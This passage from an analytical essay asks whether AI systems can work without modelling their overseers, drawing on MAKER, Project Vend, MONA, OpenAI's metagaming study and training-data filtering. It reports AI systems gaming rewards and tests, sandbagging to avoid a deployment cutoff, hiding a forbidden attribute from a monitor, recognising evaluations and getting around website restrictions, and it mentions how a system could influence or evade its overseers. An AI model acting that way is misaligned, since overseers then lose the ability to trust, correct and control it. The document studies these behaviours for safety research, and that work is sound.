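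Drexler proposed a remedy for a similar problem. If a developer rewards an adviser for the results its advice produces, the adviser gains by manipulating the client into accepting it. Drexler suggested judging advice by what would happen *if* the client accepted it, which removes that gain. For the launch, this means scoring every plan as though head office will let it run. The plan without the lease is then worth $420,000 and the plan with it $400,000, so the plan without the lease scores higher. The drawback is that the forecaster no longer warns anyone about plans that head office is likely to cancel.

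### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) divides a task about as finely as possible. Its system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

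Each agent, a copy of a small OpenAI model, made a single move. It received the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. It replied with its move and the new position, which the system passed to the next agent. No agent saw the earlier history of the game.

An agent that is wrong once in 500 moves would make about 2,100 mistakes over the whole puzzle, so MAKER had agents vote on every move until one answer was three votes ahead. It also threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these often come from confused reasoning. If an agent errs with probability ε (epsilon), and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong move, the chance that the wrong move wins is

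ε³ / (ε³ + (1 − ε)³).

For an error rate of 1 in 500, this is about 1 in 124 million, so the chance of any mistake over a million moves is less than 1 percent.

So a system can complete an extremely long task even though none of its parts has an overall plan. But the rule the researchers gave the agents already contains the whole strategy, which is to move the smallest disc one peg along in a fixed direction, then make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disc, and repeat. The agent can also see everything that matters from the position, and there is always one correct move. None of this is true of the grinder launch, where nobody can write out the steps beforehand and two good managers might choose differently.

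Voting also corrects only mistakes that vary from one agent to the next. If every copy of a model wrongly believes that the rival can easily find another factory, a thousand votes won't correct the mistake. The puzzle also didn't require modeling leverage, because discs don't respond to the player. MAKER's result is strong evidence about carrying out long procedures reliably, but little evidence about which systems can do without a strategic model when no procedure exists yet.

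### An AI shopkeeper gets a manager

Anthropic divided the work of a real business after first trying a single agent. *Project Vend* (2025) describes that first phase, in which a Claude agent known as Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. Employees talked it into discounts and free goods, it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and it passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. One employee questioned its 25 percent discount for Anthropic staff, pointing out that staff made up 99 percent of its customers. Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

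In the second phase of *Project Vend*, described in its second report (2025), Anthropic added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, and an agent called Clothius that made custom merchandise. Cash set targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Claudius also got newer models, better software for tracking customers and stock, and stricter instructions.

| Measure | Change after the chief executive arrived |
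|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80 percent |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

The business improved over the second phase, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. But Cash deserves little of the credit. It turned down more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers and approved about eight times as many. Refunds are also more expensive than discounts, since refunding an item gives up five times as much revenue as discounting it by 20 percent. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite Cash's decisions as chief executive.

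Procedures helped more. When a customer requested a new product, Claudius now had to research the price and delivery time before answering. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but they were realistic. The merchandise agent also succeeded, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear separation between its job and Claudius's. But Anthropic didn't test the changes one at a time, and customers had begun to tire of asking for deals, so it isn't known how much each change contributed.

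The two agents failed for reasons that matter for any system that divides a goal. Cash was the same underlying model as Claudius and shared its blind spots, so putting Cash above Claudius added a level of approval but no better understanding of the customers. The procedure worked because Anthropic's staff had seen Claudius quote prices without checking them. Like the rule in the Tower of Hanoi, it contained knowledge that people had worked out beforehand.

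The shop's trading also improved while Claudius remained badly confused about who was in charge. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested. Claudius then announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive, and the people running the project had to take back control. Claudius evidently didn't need an accurate model of its overseers for routine selling. But people kept having to rescue the shop, so this is weak evidence that an unsupervised business could do without one.

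### What modularity changes

Carlsmith's company example draws on a suggestion Garfinkel made in discussion. In Open Philanthropy's review of the report, Garfinkel argued that the difference between one unified system and a large network of systems might matter far more than Carlsmith allowed. He expected a good deal of modularity. If that is right, he wrote, institutions are a better guide to advanced AI than human psychology, and dangerous behaviour may come more from how developers connect the parts than from how they train each one. Keeping people involved would also be a more promising safeguard in that case. He suggested a definition that would exclude a loose network of thousands of separate models.

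Carlsmith agreed with much of this. He wrote that Google is in some sense an agent, but that predicting its behaviour as though it were a very large human will often go wrong. He also said he would be more optimistic if power-seeking emerged only from the interaction of the parts.

Carlsmith doubted that modularity answers the worry. Developers use machine learning because they don't know how to program the necessary thinking by hand, and for the same reason they may struggle to build a capable system out of simple parts. Much of the useful thinking would then happen inside the modules, and people could find both the modules and the institution they form opaque. He allowed that developers might keep each module's thinking limited or short-term and build the planner from such modules.

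He thinks modularity matters only if it makes the system easier to understand or control. A single neural network may also have specialised parts, but that alone would not be reassuring. By this standard, the grinder company is better off with separate systems, because a person can read the question about the rival's factory. The advantage disappears if the systems exchange thousands of messages an hour and nobody reads them.

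### Keeping the overall model in a person

The most direct way to withhold strategic awareness from a divided system is to have a human manager compare the plans. In Drexler's view, this needn't be much of a disadvantage. Speed matters in tactical decisions such as launching a defensive missile, but quality matters more in strategic ones, and a system that could make excellent decisions could also offer excellent options. A manager in a hurry could pick from a short list. She could also approve responses in advance, such as matching a rival's price cuts down to $85.

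That works for the responses the manager thinks of. If the rival does something she didn't anticipate, such as offering free coffee for a year, the systems have to wait for her or improvise. If they could prepare a response in ten minutes but she looks at proposals once a day, the company would take up to a day to do what a fully automated competitor does in ten minutes. That delay is tolerable once a quarter but not several times a week. Specialised systems are also harder to coordinate and adapt less easily when the task changes, as Carlsmith notes.

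If a manager keeps up by approving everything quickly, she no longer holds the overall model. Carlsmith points out that if a person's part in the work doesn't meaningfully constrain what the whole does, it may make no difference whether a person or an AI system does it. A person also has less control than it seems if the systems write the options. If every plan on a short list includes the warehouse lease, the manager can't choose a project that is easy to cancel. And as the systems get faster, companies will feel commercial pressure to remove her.

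### Testing the whole

Checking each part separately can't show that a divided system lacks strategic awareness. In the version of the grinder company without a forecaster, every system would pass such a check, yet the company would still shut out its rival. Testers have to treat the whole arrangement as a single planner and observe what it chooses when its leverage changes.

For example, a tester could run the same launch many times, telling the system in some runs that head office can cancel and in others that it can't. Everything else, including the price of the lease, would stay the same. If the system signs the lease more often when told that head office can cancel, then something in the arrangement represents the overseer's power and plans around it. The tester could then find where this happens by blocking one message at a time, such as the report on head office's mood, and seeing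 when the difference disappears.

If the choices don't change, the result is harder to interpret. The system may lack the model or have a rule against using it. It may also have recognised the test, as some AI models did in Vending-Bench. A negative result would be more convincing if the test offered larger stakes and less familiar ways to prevent a cancellation, especially if the system still launched products as well as a single planner with the same information. Project Vend included no such test, and MAKER's agents had no overseer to plan around.

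## Training on outcomes and training on approval

A company that doesn't want to split a job among many systems could keep one capable system and train it differently. AI companies increasingly train their agents by outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a system only for the final result of its actions. This may teach the system to take whoever scores it into account when it plans. A company could instead reward each step for how promising it looks to an overseer, and ignore what happens afterwards.

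### How the final score reaches the first step

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that high rewards followed. The total that counts for an action is its return:

*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the reward for the action, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are the rewards for the steps after it, and γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, every action gets credit for the whole final score. For example, an email an agent sends in its third step gets credit for a sale in its two-hundredth. This suits open-ended tasks, because nobody has to know in advance which steps are good.

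Suppose a system writes market reports for the kitchenware company and a grader scores them. The system first sends the grader a note on what the report will cover, and the grader uses it as a checklist. A full note lists every question the company asked, including two that the system answers badly. A selective note leaves those two out. The grader also scores the note itself, giving 1 point for the full note and none for the selective one. The same report then scores 6 points against the full note and 9 against the selective one.

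| First action | Reward for the note | Reward for the report | Return if γ = 1 | Return if γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full note | 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Selective note | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

If the system starts by choosing each note half the time, the average return with γ at 1 is 8. The selective note's return is one point above that average, and the full note's is one point below. A common training rule, the policy gradient, makes actions with above-average returns more likely and the others less likely. In its simplest form, with a step size of 1, it raises the share of selective notes from 50 percent to 62, 73 and 80 percent over three updates, without improving the reports.

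The rule uses only the numbers, so it has the same effect whether the system left out the two questions by chance or because it predicted the grader's reaction. Outcome training can therefore strengthen behavior that influences a grader even if the system doesn't represent the grader.

Representing the grader becomes useful when graders differ. Suppose half of them ignore the note and give the report 6 points. With these graders, the full note scores 7 and the selective one 6. Always sending the selective note now averages 7.5, always sending the full note averages 7, and choosing the note to suit the grader averages 8. Training then rewards a system for working out who is grading, even though the task is about kitchenware.

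### When tracking or influencing an overseer pays

In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues showed how to tell from a task's structure whether a system could gain in this way. They draw the task as a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects, including the system's decision and its reward. The system can have an incentive to influence a variable, which they call an instrumental control incentive, only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to the reward. In the example, the note affects the grader's checklist and the checklist affects the score, so the path exists.

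Tracking a variable is different from influencing it. Everitt and colleagues say a variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to changes in it. This can happen only if the variable affects information that the system can use to earn more reward. In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects later grades, so the best predictor responds to race even though race isn't an input. Gender is an input but has no effect on grades in the example, so the predictor gains nothing by using it.

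By the same reasoning, a system could track its overseer's judgement through indirect signs, such as the wording of instructions or how long a reply takes. This can be desirable, and Everitt and colleagues point out that people may want an AI system to have an incentive to respond to its shutdown button. It becomes dangerous when the system also gains by changing what the overseer believes or does, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell predicted an advanced system would.

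A developer can sometimes change the reward so that a system no longer gains from a harmful strategy. Suppose a website rewards a recommendation system for clicks. The posts it shows can change users' opinions, and more emotional users may be easier to predict, so the system may get more clicks by stirring them up. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The system then earns nothing by changing the user's opinions, but still earns reward by finding posts the user would like. This works only if the separate model accurately predicts what the user would have clicked before their opinions changed.

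The diagrams show whether an incentive is possible, not how strong it is, and drawing them requires knowing what affects what. They also describe the best possible behaviour, which a system may never discover in training. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models learn about their graders.

### What models learn about their graders

Much of the evidence comes from coding, where automatic tests often decide the reward. A model can pass these tests by cheating, for example by writing code that works only on the tested cases. Scoring well in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by OpenAI's Bowen Baker and colleagues as evidence that reward hacking is common when companies train models to code. It also cites Anthropic's November 2025 study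 of production training, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, which found that models trained on open cheating also behaved worse in unrelated situations.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) follows the company's model o3 through part of its training for ability, before any safety training. It uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how anything outside a task's scenario might grade or monitor the model. Such reasoning became more common on tests of ability and on tests of good behaviour. On the tests of good behaviour, the share of answers in which the model explicitly recognised that its behaviour was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although it had not trained on tests of that kind. In one test, metagaming increased while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain that increase.

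In one example, the instructions told the model not to use code for its calculations. It considered whether anyone could tell if it did, concluded that its tool use would be visible, and obeyed. Reasoning about the overseer led the model to do what the overseer wanted, but it wouldn't have obeyed if it had believed that nobody was looking.

Successful reward hacking stayed very rare during this stretch of training, so models may learn to think about graders even when cheating rarely earns reward. OpenAI suggests that such reasoning helps models earn reward on many kinds of tasks. A model that works out whether the grader gives higher scores to short or long answers will score better even when it doesn't cheat.

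One of OpenAI's tests comes closer to Carlsmith's question about being switched off, because the model answered questions after learning that a high score would stop its deployment. The model's reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over training in this version of the test, but not in the version where a low score would stop deployment. The test checks for deliberate underperformance, and the finished o3 misbehaved in 10.8 percent of runs after safety training, up from 1.7 percent before. OpenAI thinks the consequences for deployment were at least part of the model's motive. That is planning around what an overseer will do to the system itself, although the model learned of the consequence from the test.

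OpenAI often couldn't tell from o3's reasoning whether the model thought it was in a test, in training or in real use. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what the model believed about its grader and measured whether its behaviour changed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents in which the two preferences were swapped. They then gave both copies a task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

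| o3 snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the late snapshot, the model's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted. The early snapshot is harder to interpret because both sets of documents made it keep its promise more often. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents simply drew attention to honesty. But the same trend appeared in 14 coding tests with a more neutral choice, such as single or double quotation marks, where the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little.

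Before using the method on o3, Højmark and colleagues tried it on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it correctly identified the authority. They also compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a version trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the ordinary version and 86 for the one trained to cheat.

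This is better evidence than anything from Vending-Bench that a model represents an overseer's judgement and plans with it, because it changes the model's belief and holds the task fixed. But the knowledge it reveals can be narrow. A model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake only needs to know what the grader likes. A model that pursues approval to protect some other aim, for example to avoid modification, would also need to know what training does to it and what it could do afterwards, which is much closer to strategic awareness. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish these models, because both try to please the grader while the grader is there.

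They also report Anthropic's findings about Claude Fable 5, based on readings from inside the model. The model internally distinguished training tasks that were easier to cheat on from those that were harder, and the distinction grew over training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of graders, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is a rare comparison of a system with and without part of its representation of an overseer. The fall in reward doesn't show that the model did worse work, since some of the lost reward may have come from cheating.

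Agents can also pay attention to how they are scored while they work. METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation spent days trying to trick its scorer (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

### Rewarding a step for its prospects

At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed training that keeps a system from learning schemes spread over several steps, even when no overseer can detect them. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". After each step, the system receives

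*r* = *r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is the step's immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects of the task. Training then makes the step more or less likely on the basis of this sum alone. Nothing that happens later counts, which is the same as setting γ to 0.

In the report example, an overseer who reads the two notes might think the full note is a better basis for a useful report. The overseer might then give it 5 points for approval and the selective note 2. The full note earns 1 + 5 = 6 points in total, and the selective note earns 0 + 2 = 2. The 9 points the report later gets still affect how the system learns to write reports, but they no longer affect how it learns to write notes.

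Grading each step is not enough by itself. Developers already reward individual steps in ordinary training, but they add the rewards up, so a system can accept a lower reward for an early step if that step brings a larger one later. The selective note is an example. MONA differs because it never passes the later reward back to the earlier step.

Farquhar and colleagues used the diagrams of Everitt and colleagues to prove that ordinary training gives a system an incentive to control every later state and reward, while MONA gives it an incentive to control only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval. A system trained with MONA therefore gains nothing by setting up a later trick, but it can still gain by making a step look better to the overseer than it is.

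### Three experiments against ordinary training

In each of three experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave both kinds of training the same feedback and varied only how many steps ahead to look when crediting an action. Two of the experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, and had two steps each.

| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then code that passes them | Trivial tests and code that passes little else | More varied tests and better code |
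| Summarise a loan application, then decide | Hinting at the applicant's nationality | Deciding without nationality |
| Push one box into a hole in front of a camera | Blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes | Pushing in one box |

In the coding task, the model first wrote ten tests for a problem, and another model scored them for correctness but not coverage. It then wrote code, which earned points for passing those tests and lost 0.002 points per character. Ordinary training taught it to make the tests easy. When the problem was to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then a program that returned the list unchanged.

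The model trained with MONA sorted the list. Sorting takes eight more characters than the trick, so on this problem the trick earned the ordinarily trained model as little as 0.016 points more than a correct program would have. The ordinarily trained model scored higher on its own tests but lower on separate high-quality ones. Farquhar and colleagues had told both models to be bad programmers so that training had something to improve, and they think this affected learning in subtle ways.

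The model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text. In the invented data, cash flow predicted the correct decision 70 percent of the time and nationality always predicted it. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA scored roughly that. Ordinary training scored higher, although a monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost none.

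The ordinary model encoded the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. For a Welsh applicant, whom it should accept, it described a loan as small compared with her income. For an otherwise identical English applicant, it added that her disposable income was extremely low. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's score fell sharply but the MONA model's didn't.

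The model learned a code that evaded its monitor, but probably not by thinking about the monitor, much as the bakery's purchasing program could get a fair price without representing why. The researchers once reversed the monitor's reward by accident, and the model still hid nationality even though it would have gained by mentioning it. They think Gemini was already disinclined to mention nationality before the training began.

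**Grid world.** A simple program moved boxes around a small grid. It got 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the game as soon as it saw a box go in, but if the program blocked the camera with a box, it could push in two boxes. If the intended solution takes 8 steps and the trick takes 20, the program earns 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 points with the intended solution and 2 − 0.20 = 1.80 with the trick. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces this experiment, reports that ordinary training led to the trick 91.5 percent of the time. MONA with ideal approval never led to the trick, and led to the intended one-box solution 99.9 percent of the time.

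Farquhar and colleagues left a fourth experiment out of the main paper because its results were inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each would have earned more if they had taken turns winning at very low prices. The researchers expected agents that learned from the whole series to discover this. The agents did try to coordinate, either by telling each other their limits or by encoding them in their opening bids (0.0001 for a high limit, 0.01 for a low one). But they then went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA.

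The researchers blame the learning set-up, which was more complicated than in the other experiments. Still, agents trained on outcomes do not always find a profitable scheme that depends on another agent's cooperation. The agents that formed cartels in Vending-Bench were far more capable and had been trained on far more text about price-fixing.

### What MONA withholds

MONA withholds the reward for schemes that take more than one step, but it doesn't remove knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues write that a system may know how to cheat undetectably but won't, because later gains don't affect how training treats the current step. A language model will also have learned a lot about overseers from text. The theorem on immediate goals shows that a short-sighted agent doesn't need a world model, but the agent may still have one. The researchers measured their models' behavior and didn't examine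 what the models represented.

We might even expect a MONA-trained system to know its overseer well, because approval makes up much of its reward and it gains by predicting what the overseer will find promising. Carlsmith gives the example of a robot hand that people trained by rating its attempts to grasp an object. It learned to place itself so that it only looked as though it was grasping. That trick takes one step, so MONA wouldn't prevent it, but MONA would prevent a system from spending ten steps winning the overseer's confidence in order to exploit that confidence in the eleventh.

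Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that removing an incentive doesn't guarantee how a system will behave. A system may find by chance a trick whose first step earns approval for other reasons. Or its developers may have given it a character that leads it to cheat even though its reinforcement learning never rewarded cheating.

MONA relies on the overseer for foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it finds the best possible policy if the approval perfectly reflects the value of each step, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval reflects how well the expert would do after that step. But the system learns to do something clever only if the overseer can see that it is promising. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, one move looked like a blunder to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. A program trained with MONA would have had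 great difficulty learning that move.

The grinder company faces the same limit. If its overseer doesn't see that paying the factory for exclusive supply would delay the rival, under MONA the system gets no credit for the contract, however much money the contract makes. The system could explain the idea to her before she judges it, but this would also give it more room to persuade her of bad ideas.

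The problem returns when results inform the approval. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tried approving each summary according to the decision that a fixed copy of the model would make from it. The system learned to slant the summary so that the copy would use nationality without detecting it. They list ways to build approval from the safest, where the overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself, to the riskiest, where she watches what happens and rewards each step accordingly. The last is the same as ordinary training on outcomes. Using a prediction market falls in between and could also fail. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and bet that the decision will score well, leading the overseer to reward the trick without understanding it.

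The reproduction's results depended heavily on the kind of approval used. When it replaced the ideal approval with approval that a model had learned, the best version still never blocked the camera, but it pushed in one box only 11.9 percent of the time. These were small pilot runs, and the failure seems to come from too little training rather than new cheating, so the figure isn't a good estimate of how much MONA reduces performance. Still, a company would have to use learned approval, since nobody can calculate the ideal approval for running a business.

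Approving each step also takes more work than scoring results. Suppose a company trains a system on 10,000 attempts at a task with 200 steps. If an overseer needs one minute to score each result, scoring takes about 167 hours. If approving each step also takes a minute, approval takes about 33,000 hours, or more than 16 years of full-time work. AI overseers would have to do most of that work.

An AI that can judge which of a chief executive's decisions will turn out well in three years needs a broad model of how boards, rivals and customers respond. If it only predicted and never planned, it wouldn't be strategically aware by Carlsmith's definition, so this arrangement might still be safer. But the company would still rely on that knowledge, in a different system.

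### Long tasks and long training

Carlsmith considered short-sighted systems in his 2021 report, four years before MONA. He thought short-term objectives might well help, because a system that cares only about the next few minutes has little reason to seem trustworthy now so that people will deploy it later. But he warned that a very capable system could still do great harm in a short time, and he gave two reasons not to rely on this approach.

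His first reason is that people and institutions have long-term aims and will probably want AI to take over long-term work, such as running factories, managing experiments or pursuing political outcomes. Short-sighted systems could do parts of that work, including writing long-term plans, while people stayed in charge of the rest. But Carlsmith expected competition to push people towards automating this work more and more fully.

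MONA addresses some of this, because the overseer judges each step by its expected long-term effects, even though training optimises only one step at a time. A system could learn to carry out a three-year plan if the overseer could recognise each good step. MONA helps less when no overseer would recognise the best steps, and a competitor that trains on results could find them. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less measured reward than ordinary training, almost by definition. They don't recommend it for today's systems, where developers can still mostly detect and correct cheating. They developed it for systems whose strategies people could no longer follow.

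Carlsmith's other reason is that training may not keep systems short-sighted. Developers select systems that perform well and have little direct control over what those systems end up pursuing. He thought training on tasks with many sequential steps would probably produce far-sighted systems by default. But he added that short-sightedness is a fairly coarse property, which might make it easier to produce and check for than other properties.

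MONA avoids this difficulty only if developers use it throughout, or if it can undo what earlier training taught. Farquhar and colleagues tested the second possibility in the grid world. They took a program that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA until it stopped. The program was tiny, though, and the test covered only its behaviour. A language model trained on outcomes for months might stop using a scheme but still encode how it works.

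Developers could also compromise by giving each action credit for results up to a few steps later. In the grid world, raising that limit made the program better at the task and more likely to block the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the program started doing it only at a higher limit. A company would have to set the limit below the length of the shortest dangerous scheme, and it would not know that length. A purchasing system might need only two emails to mislead its owner, while a useful order can easily take ten.

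## Restricting tools and restricting knowledge

Developers can also restrict a system directly, whatever rewards it was trained on. They can take away options, such as sending email or spending money. They can keep it from learning certain facts, or let it learn everything and try to build it without goals of its own. Carlsmith discusses similar measures as ways to prevent unwanted power-seeking, but they differ in how they affect strategic awareness.

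| Intervention | Example | Can it limit strategic awareness? | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing options | No access to the company's bank account | Not directly, but it limits what an aware system can achieve | Knowledge of what the money could do |
| Removing knowledge | Training text that leaves out a topic | Yes, as long as the system can't recover the knowledge | The ability to plan and draw inferences |
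| Removing goals | A system that only estimates probabilities | Yes, because a system that makes no plans can't plan with what it knows | A model of how power works |

### A contractor without the password

Carlsmith imagines hiring a contractor called Bob. Each of them wants money for himself, which need not cause trouble. Carlsmith pays Bob for his work, doesn't give him access to the company's bank account, and relies on the law and social pressure to make theft unattractive. Withholding access limits Bob's options and the threat of punishment changes his incentives, but Bob still knows what the money could buy.

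The same is true of an AI system, because both of Carlsmith's test questions are hypothetical. A system can work out what would happen if it had more computing power without having any way to get it. A purchasing system that can't open the account can therefore be just as strategically aware as one that can.

Carlsmith warns that this kind of control depends on the contractor's abilities. If Bob were better at hacking, he might get into the account without Carlsmith knowing, and if he were better at avoiding detection, theft might seem worthwhile. Security therefore has to improve as AI systems do, though other AI systems could help with it.

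Even a system that can only answer questions can still influence whoever reads the answers. If the bakery's owner follows 95 percent of a system's recommendations without checking them, the system affects her purchases almost as much as one that places the orders itself.

### One model, two products

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and is available to everyone. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. In the first such pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 answer queries to Fable on some topics. This happened in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, and affected some harmless requests because Anthropic had set the safeguards cautiously.

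Anthropic restricts how the model is deployed, so if Mythos 5.2 can predict what would follow from resisting a shutdown, the model behind Fable 5.2 can too. The safeguards are also meant to stop people from misusing the model. An agent that began planning how to evade its owner's control while buying flour would probably not trigger them, since its plan need not involve hacking or biology.

Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in October 2026, after Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites. This limits the harm a test can do, but it doesn't change what Claude knows about the web.

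It also makes the tests less like real use. Carlsmith points out that a system is easier to trust when it works in conditions like those in which people checked its behaviour. If a system has more influence after release than it had during testing, its circumstances have changed, and a sophisticated system might notice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), leading models are starting to show situational awareness reliably in experiments, which lets them respond differently when they are being evaluated.

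### Training text without dangerous biology

Removing knowledge gets closer to the definition, because a system can't plan with a fact that it doesn't have and can't work out. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing knowledge related to biological weapons from the training text before training began.

Their full filter had two stages. A program first searched for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 specialist documents. Documents with at least two of these terms went to a small classifier trained on labelled examples to distinguish dangerous from ordinary biology. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document that would have gone to it, about 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training.

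They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) on filtered and unfiltered text, and tested them on harmless facts that tend to go with dangerous knowledge. Some of the multiple-choice questions were easy to guess, and always picking the longest of the four answers got 46 percent right, so the researchers also used a version in which the models couldn't compare the answers. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but they kept their general knowledge.

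The ignorance was also hard to undo. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on the missing material, the ignorance persisted for up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of specialist text. Several hundred steps or fewer can usually undo the safeguards that developers add after training, perhaps because the knowledge is still there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, reports that making a finished model "unlearn" something may suppress the behaviour without removing what produces it.

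But the filtered models could still use information that somebody gave them. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, then showed the models each question with its summary. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well. An extra safeguard that disrupts how a model processes a topic stopped models from using the summaries this way, but no model withstood an attack that combined further training with the supplied text.

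O'Brien and colleagues see a possible use for this weakness. A company that keeps its model on its own computers could train it without certain facts and let only trusted customers connect it to a database that contains them. Anthropic instead gives every copy of Fable and Mythos the knowledge. The database is also an example of how removing tools can sometimes limit awareness. A system can learn from a search engine or a company's records, so it may know less about its own situation without them.

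### Could a filter remove knowledge of power?

Knowledge of dangerous biology is fairly easy to filter out of training data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents. Knowledge of power, however, appears in almost every kind of text, including novels, news reports, history books and complaints about managers.

If a filter catches 99 percent of the documents on a topic and 20,000 documents cover it, 200 get through. If 200 million documents show somebody losing a job, bribing an official or winning over a committee, 2 million get through, which is probably plenty to learn from. Filtering by a list of terms would also work badly. Few people write about pathogens outside biology and medicine, but "boss", "price" and "vote" appear in all sorts of text. Removing every document with two such words would discard much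 of what a business wants its system to know.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens from the training data. This weakened medical ability as much as filtering whole documents did, with less damage to other abilities. Token filtering also worked better as models got larger. On medicine, their largest filtered model performed as if it had been trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Developers could still train the filtered models to respond appropriately to medical questions.

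This is encouraging because medicine is a much broader topic than biological weapons. But the models were small, with at most 1.8 billion parameters according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Medical vocabulary is also easy to pick out, so a filter can hide the name of the drug in "the senator took warfarin before the vote". Lessons about power are harder to filter when they come from a whole sentence, as in "she signed because he could have her dismissed".

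Even if a filter succeeded in removing strategic knowledge from the training data, the system would be worse at buying flour for a bakery. A buyer gets a better deal by understanding that a mill will lower its price when it might lose the sale, and that understanding is part of what the filter would have to remove. The system would also relearn it through ordinary work. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the biology that O'Brien and colleagues had filtered out, but a system that trains by buying flour would learn about leverage from every order.

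A more promising target is text about how companies test, monitor, retrain and shut down AI systems. Much of it is recent and technical, and a model doesn't need it to launch a product such as a coffee grinder. Claude Fable 5.2 might have done better at Vending-Bench if it had never read the paper about the benchmark. A model without this knowledge could understand a firm's leverage over its suppliers and still do badly on Carlsmith's question about being switched off. That would separate useful competence from strategic awareness, which is impossible according to the argument from useful work. The drawback is that the same text helps a model assist engineers who build and check AI systems, work that AI companies badly want to automate.

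Filtering training data might not reduce any tendency to seek power. O'Brien and colleagues discuss studies in which models trained without toxic and other harmful text were sometimes less robust to attacks that try to draw out harmful behaviour. The researchers who ran those studies speculated that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to general tendencies, which don't depend on precise knowledge. A tendency to seek control is probably closer to these, which include rudeness, than to abilities that need precise knowledge, such as virology.

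Nobody seems to have run the experiment for strategic awareness. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research on what causes situational awareness and whether developers can prevent it is still in its early stages.

### Working out what the text left out

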